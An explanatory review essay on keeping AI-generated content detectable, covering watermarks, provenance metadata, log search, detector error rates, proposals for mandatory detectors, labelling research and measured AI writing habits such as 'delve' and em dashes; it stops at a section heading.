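# Should AI-generated content be kept detectable on purpose?

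## What makes AI content detectable, and what detection can show

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video produced by a machine-learning model. Much of it passes for human work, but some carries a trace, a feature that lets people or software recognise that AI made it. Some traces are accidents of how developers built the model, such as an overused phrase, and others are signals that developers added deliberately. A detector is a tool that tests content for a trace and reports how strong the evidence is.

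Developers can treat a trace as a flaw in the imitation and remove it through training, or they can keep or even strengthen it because other people depend on being able to tell that content is AI-generated.

### Defect or protection

One argument for calling a trace a defect is that many developers want to build systems that mimic people, and any sign of the machine makes the imitation worse. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reviews such systems, which are meant to produce creative work in someone's style, answer surveys in a respondent's place, or offer companionship. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a guide for the Brookings Institution, adds a commercial reason. Some detection methods introduce small quirks into the output, and developers and customers who want top quality may balk at a deliberately degraded product.

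The opposite view, that AI should be detectable on purpose, is older than today's chatbots. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law requiring designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and requiring the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Walsh compared it with a Californian law of 2004 that bans the public display of toy guns unless they are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones. That requirement protects the officer and whoever might otherwise get shot, while the toy's owner gains nothing from it. If detectability is a safety property in the same sense, developers owe it to the people who come across AI content, even when the person who generated the content would rather it weren't detectable.

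Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* applies this to speech. It proposes that every talking AI pass its voice through a ring modulator, the effect used for the Daleks in *Doctor Who*, at a standard frequency between 30 and 80 hertz. Listeners could then recognize an AI from a second of audio, without software. Walsh accepted exceptions for some uses, such as interactive fiction and perhaps companions for the elderly, and thought written text was a grey area. Readers may care a good deal who wrote a match report but not who compiled a table of share prices.

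Four harms come up most often as reasons to keep traces:

- **Impersonation.** A few seconds of recorded speech are now enough to clone a voice, and a scammer can use the clone to pose as a relative who urgently needs money.
- **Mass deception.** In May 2023 a fake image of the Pentagon on fire spread online, sent White House aides and reporters scrambling, and caused a dip in financial markets. MIT Technology Review's *Why watermarking AI-generated content won’t guarantee trust online* (2023) argued that signs of AI origin might have let platforms limit or label the image sooner, though the article also doubted that a watermark would have helped ordinary users to recognise the fake.
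- **Fraud in schools and science.** A teacher marking an essay, or an editor judging a paper, needs to know whose work it is. Srinivasan lists admissions and hiring alongside education.
- **Contaminated training data.** Developers train models on material from the web, and a growing share of that material comes from earlier models. Srinivasan notes that training on it can make new models worse.

Detection is more useful against some of these problems than others. Srinivasan reports that some scholars think spam and disinformation have always been harder to distribute than to produce. If they are right, a trace does little good until a platform checks for it.

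### Four kinds of trace

An **unplanned trace** is one that nobody designed. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples from AI prose: the construction "this isn't X, it's Y", and using the word "quietly" more than one would expect. Anybody can look for these habits, and commercial detection software does so without help from the model's developer. Rewording the text removes them, and a developer can also remove them, deliberately or not, by training the next model differently. Srinivasan expected in early 2024 that detectors of this kind would become less effective as models improved. By then they were already mistaking short texts, non-English texts and even the US Constitution for AI output, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had withdrawn its own detector for poor accuracy.

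A **watermark** is a signal that a developer deliberately builds into content. In Claude's text, it is a pattern in the choice between equally good words, which readers cannot see. Checking for it requires a key, the secret number that determines the pattern, so whoever holds the key decides who can check. Anthropic restricts its text detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, plus some business customers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI lets anyone check an image or audio file for its marks. Public tools are most limited for text. The family of methods that includes Claude's watermark began with a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he said he was "disappointed"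 at the lack of effective public tools. Light editing usually leaves a text watermark in place, but heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can remove it, and a very short passage may contain too little of it to detect.

**Provenance metadata** is a record of origin that travels with a file but is separate from the picture or sound. The main standard is Content Credentials, also known as C2PA after the coalition that maintains it. It adds a cryptographic signature so that readers can check who issued the record. OpenAI attaches these records to the images its tools generate. Any C2PA-aware program can read them, and they can hold far more detail than a watermark, including how someone made and edited the file and who signed for it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among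 the things that break or remove the records, which is why the company now also puts a watermark in the image. Provenance metadata doesn't work for plain text pasted into an email, because there is no file to attach a record to.

The remaining kind of trace is a provider's **logs**, its own records of what its models have generated. The content serves as its own trace because the firm can look it up. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, a video generator that the company closed in April 2026. For text, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed matching a suspect passage against everything a model had written, by meaning as well as by wording. Only the provider can run the search, though a court might order access.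 The method fails if the records are deleted, and there are good reasons to delete them, since the method requires a firm to keep its users' output indefinitely. Rewording also makes the matching less accurate, by 75% after five successive rounds of paraphrasing in a test cited by the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023).

### Detection rates and false positives

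A detector's detection rate is the share of AI-made items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags. A teacher most wants to know how likely it is that a flagged essay was AI-made, which also depends on what share of all the essays are AI-made.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 80 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 900 human essays, or 9. Of the 89 flagged essays, 80 are AI-written, so a flag is correct about nine times in ten.

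Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-written. The same detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the accused students wrote their own essays. In general, if *p* is the share of AI-written items, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, so improving *d* barely helps and only lowering *f* makes much difference. This is why Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is good enough for education or spam filtering.

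A single accuracy figure hides the problem. The detector judges about 98.8% of the essays in the second pile correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

Watermarks have an advantage here because the operator can set the false positive rate. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives an example of a scheme that favours a secret, shifting half of the vocabulary. The detector counts how many tokens, the units of text a language model produces (about three quarters of an English word each), fall in the favoured half. In unmarked text, about 50% should. In one passage 51 of 91 tokens did, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high about one time in eight. In a marked passage 72 of 100 did, and chance would produce a count at least that high about five times in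 a million. The detector scores each passage by how many standard deviations its count is above what chance predicts, which gives 1.15 for the first passage and 4.4 for the second.

The operator then picks a threshold. Puccetti's example uses 4, which gives a false positive rate of roughly 3 in 100,000 if human tokens really do fall in the favoured half by chance. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about one essay in thirty sets the size of the 990 human essays. A threshold this high also causes the detector to miss marked text, especially short passages. A marked passage of 25 tokens with the same 72% in the favoured half scores only 2.2, so the detector doesn't flag it.

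### What a result proves

A missing trace doesn't prove that a person wrote something. If Claude's detector finds no watermark in a passage, a person may have written it, or Claude may have written it before that model had a watermark. Someone may also have reworked the passage heavily, or it may come from another company's model, whose watermark needs a different key. OpenAI's public checker therefore gives no verdict when it finds no signal. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) gives a missing mark slightly more weight, as a sign that the object is not unaltered AI output. But that inference holds only if every generator marks its work and the checker can read every mark, and neither is true. Fact-checkers have had to upload an image to each provider's system in turn, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. Anyone who downloads an open-weight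 model, one whose parameters are free to run and change, can switch off its watermark.

Finding a trace also proves less than it seems to. When people ask Claude to proofread, translate or summarise, the result can carry a mark even though the ideas came from someone else. RAND calls a mark "a flag of suspicion" rather than a definitive indicator. Knowing where content came from doesn't establish whether it is true either, since an AI-generated chart can be accurate and a genuine photograph can mislead. MIT Technology Review warned of the "liar's dividend", where people grow so used to suspecting AI that they stop believing real recordings.

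How much a trace achieves depends mostly on who is trying to avoid it. A careless user pastes a chatbot's answer without thinking about detection, while a determined one rewrites the text or picks a model that leaves no mark. Srinivasan's realistic aim is to make evasion troublesome enough that most AI content stays identifiable. He admits this will be of limited use in an election or a disaster, when a malicious actor can choose an unmarked model and the damage comes fast. Schneier on Security concedes the same about scammers but still favours making AI voices sound robotic, because most synthetic speech will come from a few large companies' services.

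Detection is more useful against some of the four harms than others. Training data is the most favourable case, since hardly anyone disguises a web page to fool a firm collecting text. Students are a mixed case, since only some of them try to hide their use of AI. Voice-cloning fraud is close to the worst case, because it depends on the victim not knowing the voice is fake.

### Robustness, fidelity and capacity

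A developer designing a watermark has to balance three properties, because increasing one reduces the others, other things being equal. RAND defines them as robustness (what kinds of processing the mark should survive), fidelity (how far the mark may change the original) and capacity (how many bits of information it must carry). *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper by Google's engineers on the company's image watermark, describes the same trade-off between robustness, quality and payload.

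An image has a fixed area in which to hide a message. A mark that only signals "AI-made" can spread that one fact over the whole picture, so plenty of it survives a crop. If the mark must also hold an author, a licence, an editing history and a signature, each piece of the message gets less space, which leaves less margin for error when software reads it, as *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains. The developer can restore this margin by altering the pixels more strongly, but only until people begin to notice the changes.

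A mark that can hold licence details can also hold a user's identity. MIT Technology Review gives the example of an authoritarian government using marked photographs to find the human rights defender who took them. Anthropic's text watermark contains no information about the user.

*Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) treats detection as a statistical test between a model's natural output and its marked output. It derives the smallest loss of fidelity that any scheme must accept for given rates of false positives and missed marked content. According to the paper, this loss matters in practice because users who notice a drop in quality may move to an unmarked rival. Anthropic reports no such drop for Claude, whose watermark replaces the random number that would otherwise have settled a choice between words. This method can't mark text where only one word is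 right, as in much code and many statements of fact, because there is no choice to settle.

A watermark that survives small edits can be used for forgery, because someone can change a few words to make a harmless passage harmful and the mark will still point to the company whose model wrote the original. Signed metadata is very hard to forge but very easy to remove. Puccetti found methods that come close to meeting each of the EU's requirements separately, but none that meets them all, and combining a watermark with signed metadata comes closer but still falls short.

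## The proposal to require a working detector before a model is released

The developer largely decides whether anyone can recognise a model's output, but most people who need to recognise it are not the developer's customers. Twelve researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a law to address this in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023). It would require any organisation developing a generative model for public use to demonstrate a reliable detector for the model's output before release. The detector would then be free for anyone to use.

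### The argument for the rule

Knott and colleagues argue that people need to judge human and AI work differently. They don't claim that human work is better. An employer reading a contractor's report wants to know how much work the contractor put in, and a patient reading a doctor's advice wants to know whether anyone checked it for a chatbot's errors. The group published an earlier version, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2023), through the Global Partnership on AI, an international expert forum. There they claimed a general right to know whether a person or a machine made something. The later paper relies on a more modest comparison with food labels. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but their need to know justifies requiring producers to tell them about particular products.

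The group thinks existing disclosure rules don't meet that need. A law can require a chatbot to identify itself to its user, but people who read the text after the user copies it elsewhere won't see that notice. A law can also require people who spread deepfakes to label them, but some won't comply. Readers therefore need a way to check an item for themselves.

The developer has to supply the detector because detectors that examine only the content get worse as models get better at imitating people, so reliable detection depends on support that the developer builds in. Krishna and colleagues' tests in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* are consistent with this. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT, which uses only the statistics of the text, caught 74.9% of answers by the small model GPT2-XL but only 29.8% of those by the larger OPT-13B.

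### What the developer would have to provide

The rule would cover general-purpose models intended for the public, but not spell-checkers or models that a developer builds for one client's internal use. Firms that build products on someone else's model would have no extra obligations, since the original detector still works on their output. Regulators would therefore have fairly few developers to oversee. Knott and colleagues left open whether models already in use should have to comply.

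The law would let developers choose how to detect their models' output. A developer could watermark the output, look for statistical regularities in it, or keep a private log of everything the model generates and search that. The detector would give a probability for a short text and a list of suspect segments for a longer one, much as plagiarism software does. It could return no result for very short texts, and it would classify a document with only scattered AI suggestions as human. To save users from querying each detector separately, another tool would send each item to the detectors for the most popular models and combine their results. A company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the developers themselves could run this tool.

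The group thought all this was feasible because researchers had already demonstrated both watermarks and log search, and because the leading developers know a great deal about search. Developers also have their own incentive to build detectors, which would help them keep model output out of their training data. Advertising could pay for the free service, and smaller firms could build on open-source detectors. The group expected people to find ways around any detector, so a developer would have to show that its detector worked against current evasion methods. They admitted that open-weight models would be harder to police.

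The proposal's weak point is that it doesn't define "reliable". The paper leaves acceptable error rates to whoever interprets the law, and requires only that testers use human and AI samples the detector hasn't seen. But whether a teacher can act on a flag depends on the error rate, and until a regulator sets a limit, the rule could be loose enough to have little effect or strict enough to block every release.

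### Influence on the EU's AI Act

The proposal has had little documented influence. Knott and colleagues report that the European Parliament made "some reference" to it in its 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act. The amendment they cite called for generative models to make clear that an AI system produced their content. But it was in a recital, part of the explanatory text that precedes a law's binding articles, and the group wanted the articles themselves to require a workable detection tool.

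*Recital 133* of the final EU AI Act supports requiring providers to embed technical solutions that allow both machine-readable marking and detection, but it doesn't make release depend on demonstrating a working detector. A 2024 follow-up to the proposal, *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, treats the resulting duties as an important development. The resemblance doesn't prove that the Act's drafters took the idea from the proposal. The European Commission has since given detectors a larger role in its draft guidelines. According to Managing IP's *Transparency obligations for machines or people*, the guidelines suggest that detection tools fulfil the duty to inform people under Article 50(2), the Act's marking rule.

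### Searching a log of past output

Knott and colleagues thought that logging deserved more attention than it was getting. The version that Krishna and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. The provider saves every output and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Someone submits a suspect passage, and the provider converts it in the same way.
3. The software compares the passage's vector with every stored vector and keeps the highest similarity score.
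4. If that score is above a threshold, the detector reports that the model generated the passage.

If **y′** is the vector of the suspect passage and **y**ᵢ the vector of the *i*-th stored output, the score is the largest value of (**y′** · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y′**| |**y**ᵢ|), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An exact copy scores 1 and a reworded one somewhat less. A lower threshold catches more reworded text but also flags more human text that resembles a stored output.

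Log search also avoids a theoretical objection to detectors. Other researchers had argued that as a model's writing approaches human writing, the accuracy of even the best detector must fall toward chance. A search looks for a record of the passage, so it would find it however human the prose was.

Krishna and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and used it to rewrite 300-token answers from GPT2-XL. The table gives the share of answers each method detected before and after the heaviest rewriting, with every detector set to a 1% false positive rate.

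| Method | Original answers | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier, since withdrawn | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Log search | 100% | 97.8% |

The log in this test held only 3,000 outputs. With 15 million, the search still found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books. For passages in the style of Wikipedia, it found 90.0% with one million outputs in the log and 80.4% with 15 million. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month at the time, so a real log would have outgrown the largest test within days. The search also needed passages of about 50 tokens to work well, and it found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases at 20 tokens.

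The results in the table come from BM25, a standard search-engine formula that matches words and gives rare ones more weight. With 9,000 outputs from three models in the log, a search by meaning found 75.4% of the heavily rewritten GPT2-XL answers, against 95.2% for BM25. This suggests that the paraphrases kept many distinctive words from the originals, which a more thorough rewriter might remove. The sharp drop in accuracy after five rounds of paraphrasing fits this, although *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that the text may have lost its original meaning by then, in which case a match would have been wrong.

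Storing and searching the log would not be very difficult. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output would fill 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that a laptop could search a month of it in 130 seconds. But the log can produce false matches, because models sometimes recite famous texts. If a chatbot has quoted the Gettysburg Address, the detector will attribute Lincoln's words to the chatbot unless the provider also searches its training data.

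Privacy is a more serious problem. The detector checks text against the chatbot's replies to every user, and those replies often repeat what the user typed. By submitting guesses, an outsider could learn whether a private statement had ever appeared in a reply. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers return only yes or no, limit the number of queries, strip out private details, and admit only trusted users, such as teachers who agree not to misuse the system. Restricting access to trusted users is incompatible with a detector that anybody may use, so a developer who chose logging would have to give up either some privacy or some of what Knott and colleagues asked for.

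### Fuzzy provenance

A related proposal would let the public do the searching. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* asks the US standards agency NIST to issue guidance for platforms that host text. A reader would highlight a passage and, with one click, see any watermark or other origin data, and then a list of web pages containing exactly the same words. The memo calls these matches "fuzzy provenance" because they only sometimes reveal where a text came from. A reader who looked up a claim that ginger beats chemotherapy would find fact-checks and unreliable posts, and could conclude that the claim isn't credible without knowing who or what first wrote it.

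Ordinary search engines can already do this without the cooperation of whoever spreads the text. It also gives the reader context instead of a verdict. But exact matching fails on reworded text, which log search was meant to handle.

An optional part of the plan would let search engines index the records of free chatbots, so that a match could appear as, for example, a "ChatGPT Record". The index would hold only the chatbot's side of each conversation, without personal information. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that someone might still identify the user by reading the replies together and inferring the questions. It suggests removing the names of neighbourhoods but keeping those of states, shuffling the order of the replies, and taking down records on request. Asking for users' consent would protect them better, but the Federation warns that this could greatly reduce the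 reliability of the search. Paid services would not be indexed, so a propagandist could avoid the index by paying for a subscription.

### Public and restricted detectors

A detector that anyone can use also helps people remove watermarks, because they can keep rewriting and testing a passage until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, add that a fully open tool helps forgers, who can adjust unmarked content until it appears to carry the watermark. Developers are divided on public access, with Anthropic restricting its text detector and OpenAI offering a public checker.

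Knott and colleagues reply that a contest between detection and evasion will happen with or without their law. People trying to evade detection can query a downloadable detector without limit, but a developer that runs the detector on its own servers can cap queries and look out for a series of near-identical submissions. Log search has to run on the provider's servers because only the provider has the log. A cap slows somebody who tries hundreds of variants, but it does little to stop a student who rewrites an essay once and checks that it passes.

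Restricting access to the detector prevents outsiders from verifying the developer's claims about its accuracy, and it leaves the employer and the patient in the original argument unable to check anything. A public service with limits on queries keeps most of the proposal's benefit but is somewhat less robust against determined users, many of whom could switch to an unmarked model anyway.

### Trust in unlabelled content

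If some AI content carries a label, people may assume that everything else is genuine. Psychologists first described this "implied truth effect" for fact-checkers' warnings, and it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels on 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each participant saw 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image, and said whether they believed the claim. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw a third of the posts mislabelled.

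Participants rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 for the group without labels, on a measure where 0 means guessing. They relied on the labels even when many were wrong. Even so, about three quarters wanted such labels on real platforms.

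In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured the side effect more directly. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and in two of three groups they labelled three of the six AI images. A label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. In separate analyses, this increase was statistically significant for authentic photographs but not for unlabelled AI images. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

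Two experiments with 11,044 respondents in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence of this effect for political images, and found that labels did not affect whether people thought the images were truthful. Partial labelling seems likely to make unlabelled content look slightly more authentic, but the size of the effect probably depends on the material and the questions researchers ask.

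All these experiments tested labels in a feed, whereas the proposed detector gives a result only when someone requests a check. Users could still mistake "no trace found" for a sign that the content is trustworthy, and a platform that used the detector to label posts automatically would face the same problem as the labels in the experiments. Labelling more AI content would solve part of this, because people could more safely assume that unlabelled content was made by humans, but that content could still be false.

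### Honest users and anonymous speakers

People also trust work less once they learn that AI helped make it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure reduced trust, whether or not participants had already suspected AI. It also cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when researchers presented them as AI-generated. A detector would impose this penalty on people who use AI openly and for good reasons, such as someone polishing an essay in a second language.

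The proposed detector would partly address this problem by marking AI-written segments and ignoring scattered suggestions. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which readers distrusted headlines with AI labels because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. A report that only one paragraph came from a model would correct that assumption. It wouldn't help a writer who used a chatbot to translate their own ideas, because every sentence would come from the model. More detailed disclosure doesn't reliably remove the penalty either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which detailed disclosures on news articles led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they had said they preferred the detail.

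The trust penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal or easier to verify. When researchers showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles under different labels, the AI label reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* calls this the "Replicant Effect". Most of the web is now such a mixture, so for now people who are honest about using AI lose some trust.

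A detector that searches stored chatbot output could expose anonymous speakers. When a whistleblower drafts a statement with a chatbot, the provider may keep a copy. If it stores account details with that copy, a court order or data breach could connect the statement to its author. A watermark that marks text only as AI-made doesn't require such a record. The rule Knott and colleagues proposed would allow either method, but log search was far better at detecting rewritten text in the 2023 tests. Developers under pressure to prove reliability would therefore have a reason to choose the method that is worse for privacy. Such a law would need separate limits on what logs may contain and how long providers may keep them.

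### Standards and audits

Nemecek and colleagues ask how anyone would know that a detector works, a question the 2023 proposal left open. They argue that laws and official policies on watermarking assume without good reason that marks survive editing, that outsiders can check for them, and that companies will cooperate voluntarily. California's law, for example, requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but sets no numerical threshold for meeting that standard.

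To illustrate the first problem, they generated five passages with one of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models and the company's SynthID-Text watermark. The detector recognised four of the five originals but none of the five paraphrases or five summaries. The test used only five prompts, and even the recognised originals scored between 0.520 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so it is weak evidence of how well Google's own service performs. It is most useful as an example of what outsiders have to resort to when there is no agreed test.

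Companies have little reason to provide working detectors voluntarily. A firm gets good publicity from announcing a watermark whether or not it works, and may lose users if it marks its output while competitors don't. Political support for watermarking can also end. Fifteen companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the Biden administration, and in 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the executive order that had promoted watermarking.

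The remedy that Nemecek and colleagues propose has three layers:

- **Technical requirements.** A shared library of tests would put every scheme through the same edits, such as paraphrase and translation for text or compression and cropping for images, and publish the error rates. NIST would certify the results, while a faster-moving consortium maintained the tests.
- **Audits.** Independent assessors would test each system before release, at intervals afterwards, and after any serious failure. They would submit content and observe the detector's answers without seeing its key.
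- **Enforcement.** Systems would need certification for sensitive uses such as elections and education. Firms that failed or refused an audit could face fines, the loss of a licence, or a place on a public list.

The second layer could resolve the dispute over access, since an auditor can verify a detector's accuracy without the developer making it public. Ordinary readers would still have to rely on others to do the checking. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would slow development, especially for small firms and open-source projects, and that a model could pass in one country and fail in another.

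Their draft scorecard also shows how hard it would be to choose a pass mark. For full marks, a text watermark must survive at least 90% of paraphrasing tools, and a detector must wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of human texts. In the 2023 tests, heavy paraphrasing by a single tool removed almost half of the watermark detections. Log search lost far fewer detections, but at a false positive rate ten times the scorecard's limit. A regulator who demanded full marks might have kept every text model off the market that year, while a much lower pass mark would have approved detectors that one round of paraphrasing could often defeat.

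## Unplanned traces in AI writing and AI music

Readers learned to recognise AI text by unplanned habits, such as overusing the word "delve". Researchers have since measured some of these habits, and their results show how common AI-assisted writing has become and how quickly a habit can fade once people know about it.

### Excess words in biomedical papers

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in abstracts with how often they would have expected them to appear based on earlier years. Statisticians used the same method to estimate how many people COVID-19 killed, comparing actual deaths with expected deaths. The researchers took 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share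 of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024 to estimate what that share would have been if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in about 14 times as many. Common words had smaller proportional increases but larger absolute ones. "Potential", for instance, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. The pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of medicine, but mostly through words for research topics, such as "remdesivir". Of the 454 words whose use grew unusually in 2024, 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

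If an extra 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential", and nothing else explains the jump, a language model helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by grouping words and counting any abstract that contained at least one of them. A group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. They settled on a minimum of 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

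The words also began to appear together more often. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in full papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024, as one would expect if the same tool were producing both words.

Kobak and colleagues' figure is a minimum because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of the listed words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to estimate the actual share, using 1.19 million full papers. Suppose a share *e* of papers would contain a marker word without AI, a share *o* really does, and a share *a* of AI-assisted papers does. If *b* is the share of papers that are AI-assisted, then

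*o* = (1 − *b*)*e* + *ba*, so *b* = (*o* − *e*) / (*a* − *e*).

Nobody can observe *a*, but it can't be more than 1, so *b* is at least (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, were AI-assisted. The researchers then searched for the group of words that gave the highest minimum. Nearly every paper contained at least one word from the best groups, so *a* was probably close to 1 and the minimum was probably close to the true share.

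By this method, 89% of the papers from December 2025 and 68% of the abstracts had some AI-assisted text. In passages of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. These figures count text that AI lightly edited as well as text that it wrote.

The estimate is sensitive to *e*, which the researchers get by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. To compare countries, they used a fixed list of words. At least one of these words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which led to an estimate of 68% for 2025. If human authors had raised their own rate to 90% by picking up the style from what they read, the same formula would give only 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues think such copying is slower and smaller than direct AI editing. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents used AI to help them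 write.

### How fast a known habit fades

"Delve" became less useful as a marker of AI writing almost as soon as it became famous. In March and April 2024, about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release, researchers published lists of words that it overused in peer reviews and scientific papers. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words through the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024 and began to fall in April. It was still far more common than expected in PubMed for 2024 as a whole, probably because journal articles appear months after they are written.

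Other researchers credited the drop to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the drop began too early for that, and that a new model would have taken time to affect published abstracts. They think authors had learned which words looked bad and were removing them. "Significant", which they had identified in a less widely cited paper as another word ChatGPT uses often, kept rising. Few readers would find such an ordinary word suspicious.

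Em dashes took longer to spread. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, checked the discussion sections of 69,632 preprints on medRxiv, a server for health research. The share containing an em dash was about 4% before ChatGPT and through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Acknowledgements and data statements, which few authors would polish with AI, showed essentially no rise. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em dashes also more than doubled in the press releases of US members of Congress in 2025, though the study failed one of its own validation checks and presents the result as exploratory.

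The em dash was already a standing joke about AI writing when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 14 November 2025 that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. He called this a "small-but-happy win", Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported. OpenAI had not changed the default, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warned that asking in an ordinary prompt might not work.

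The defaults soon changed too. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models in February and March 2026 for essays on everyday topics. In September, the marketing agency Graphite compared newer models with human writers on about 10,000 matched topics. Its chief AI officer published the main results in *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), and *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reported an update for Anthropic's latest model.

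| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 10.62 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 9.09 | Freeburg |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.43 | Freeburg |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (Meta) | 0 | Freeburg |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 on average, from 0.33 to 17.12 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.92 | Franzen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.015 | Franzen |

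The two sets of tests used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. But within about four months of Altman's post, OpenAI's default model was using em dashes less often than the human average. By September, its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used them 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, according to Druck.

Em dash use changed more slowly in published writing than in the models' output. In the first four months of 2026, 20.9% of medRxiv discussion sections contained an em dash, about the same as in 2025. Readers who still treat em dashes as a sign of AI may now guess less accurately than if they ignored them, since an unedited article by Astra or Opus 5.5 is less likely to contain one than an article by a person.

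### Why post-training narrows style

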